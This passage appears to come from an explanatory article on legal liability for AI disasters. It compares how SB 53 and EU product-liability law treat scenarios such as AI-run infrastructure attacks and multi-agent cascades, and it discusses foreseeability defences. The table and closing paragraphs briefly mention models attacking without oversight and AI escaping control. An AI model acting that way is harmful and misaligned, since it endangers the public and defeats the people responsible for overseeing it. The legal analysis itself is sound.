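| AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Covers attacks a model carries out without meaningful oversight, but not a human hacker's use of AI as an assistant | Mentions offensive cyber capabilities and interference with infrastructure |
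| Cascade among many agents | Covers it only if an advanced model does one of the three listed things. A fall in share values doesn't count as damage | Mentions the effects of interaction, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city |
| Failure nobody has described | Covers it only if it was foreseeable and fits the list | Doesn't mention it, but its list of examples is open-ended |

After a disaster on this list, a company would struggle to argue that nobody had imagined such a thing, but it could still argue that its particular risk was not foreseeable. SB 53 requires companies to assess only foreseeable risks, so a company that never looked for a risk may say that it could not have foreseen it. Courts usually guard against this by asking what a reasonable company would have foreseen, as the Australian judges did with the Ruby Princess.

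Neither law would decide a claim for compensation. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but victims would normally have to sue for negligence under older law. Their lawyers could cite SB 53 as evidence that the danger was well known. They could also use the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, which are a dated record of what each company was considering. A company can't later plead that it never thought of loss of control if its framework discusses it, and would have to explain the omission if it doesn't, because SB 53 names that risk.

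European law comes closer to allowing surprise as an explicit defence. Under a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, victims don't have to prove negligence. But a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, when considering an earlier version of this defence, that the test was the most advanced accessible knowledge.

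By that test, a published safety study could defeat the defence even if nobody at the company had read it. But the study would have to make the defect itself discoverable, and a general warning that AI might escape control would probably not be enough. The defence would be strongest for a failure nobody had described. In the other three scenarios, a company would need to show that nobody could have found the specific fault, even though the kind of disaster it caused had appeared in legislation for years.
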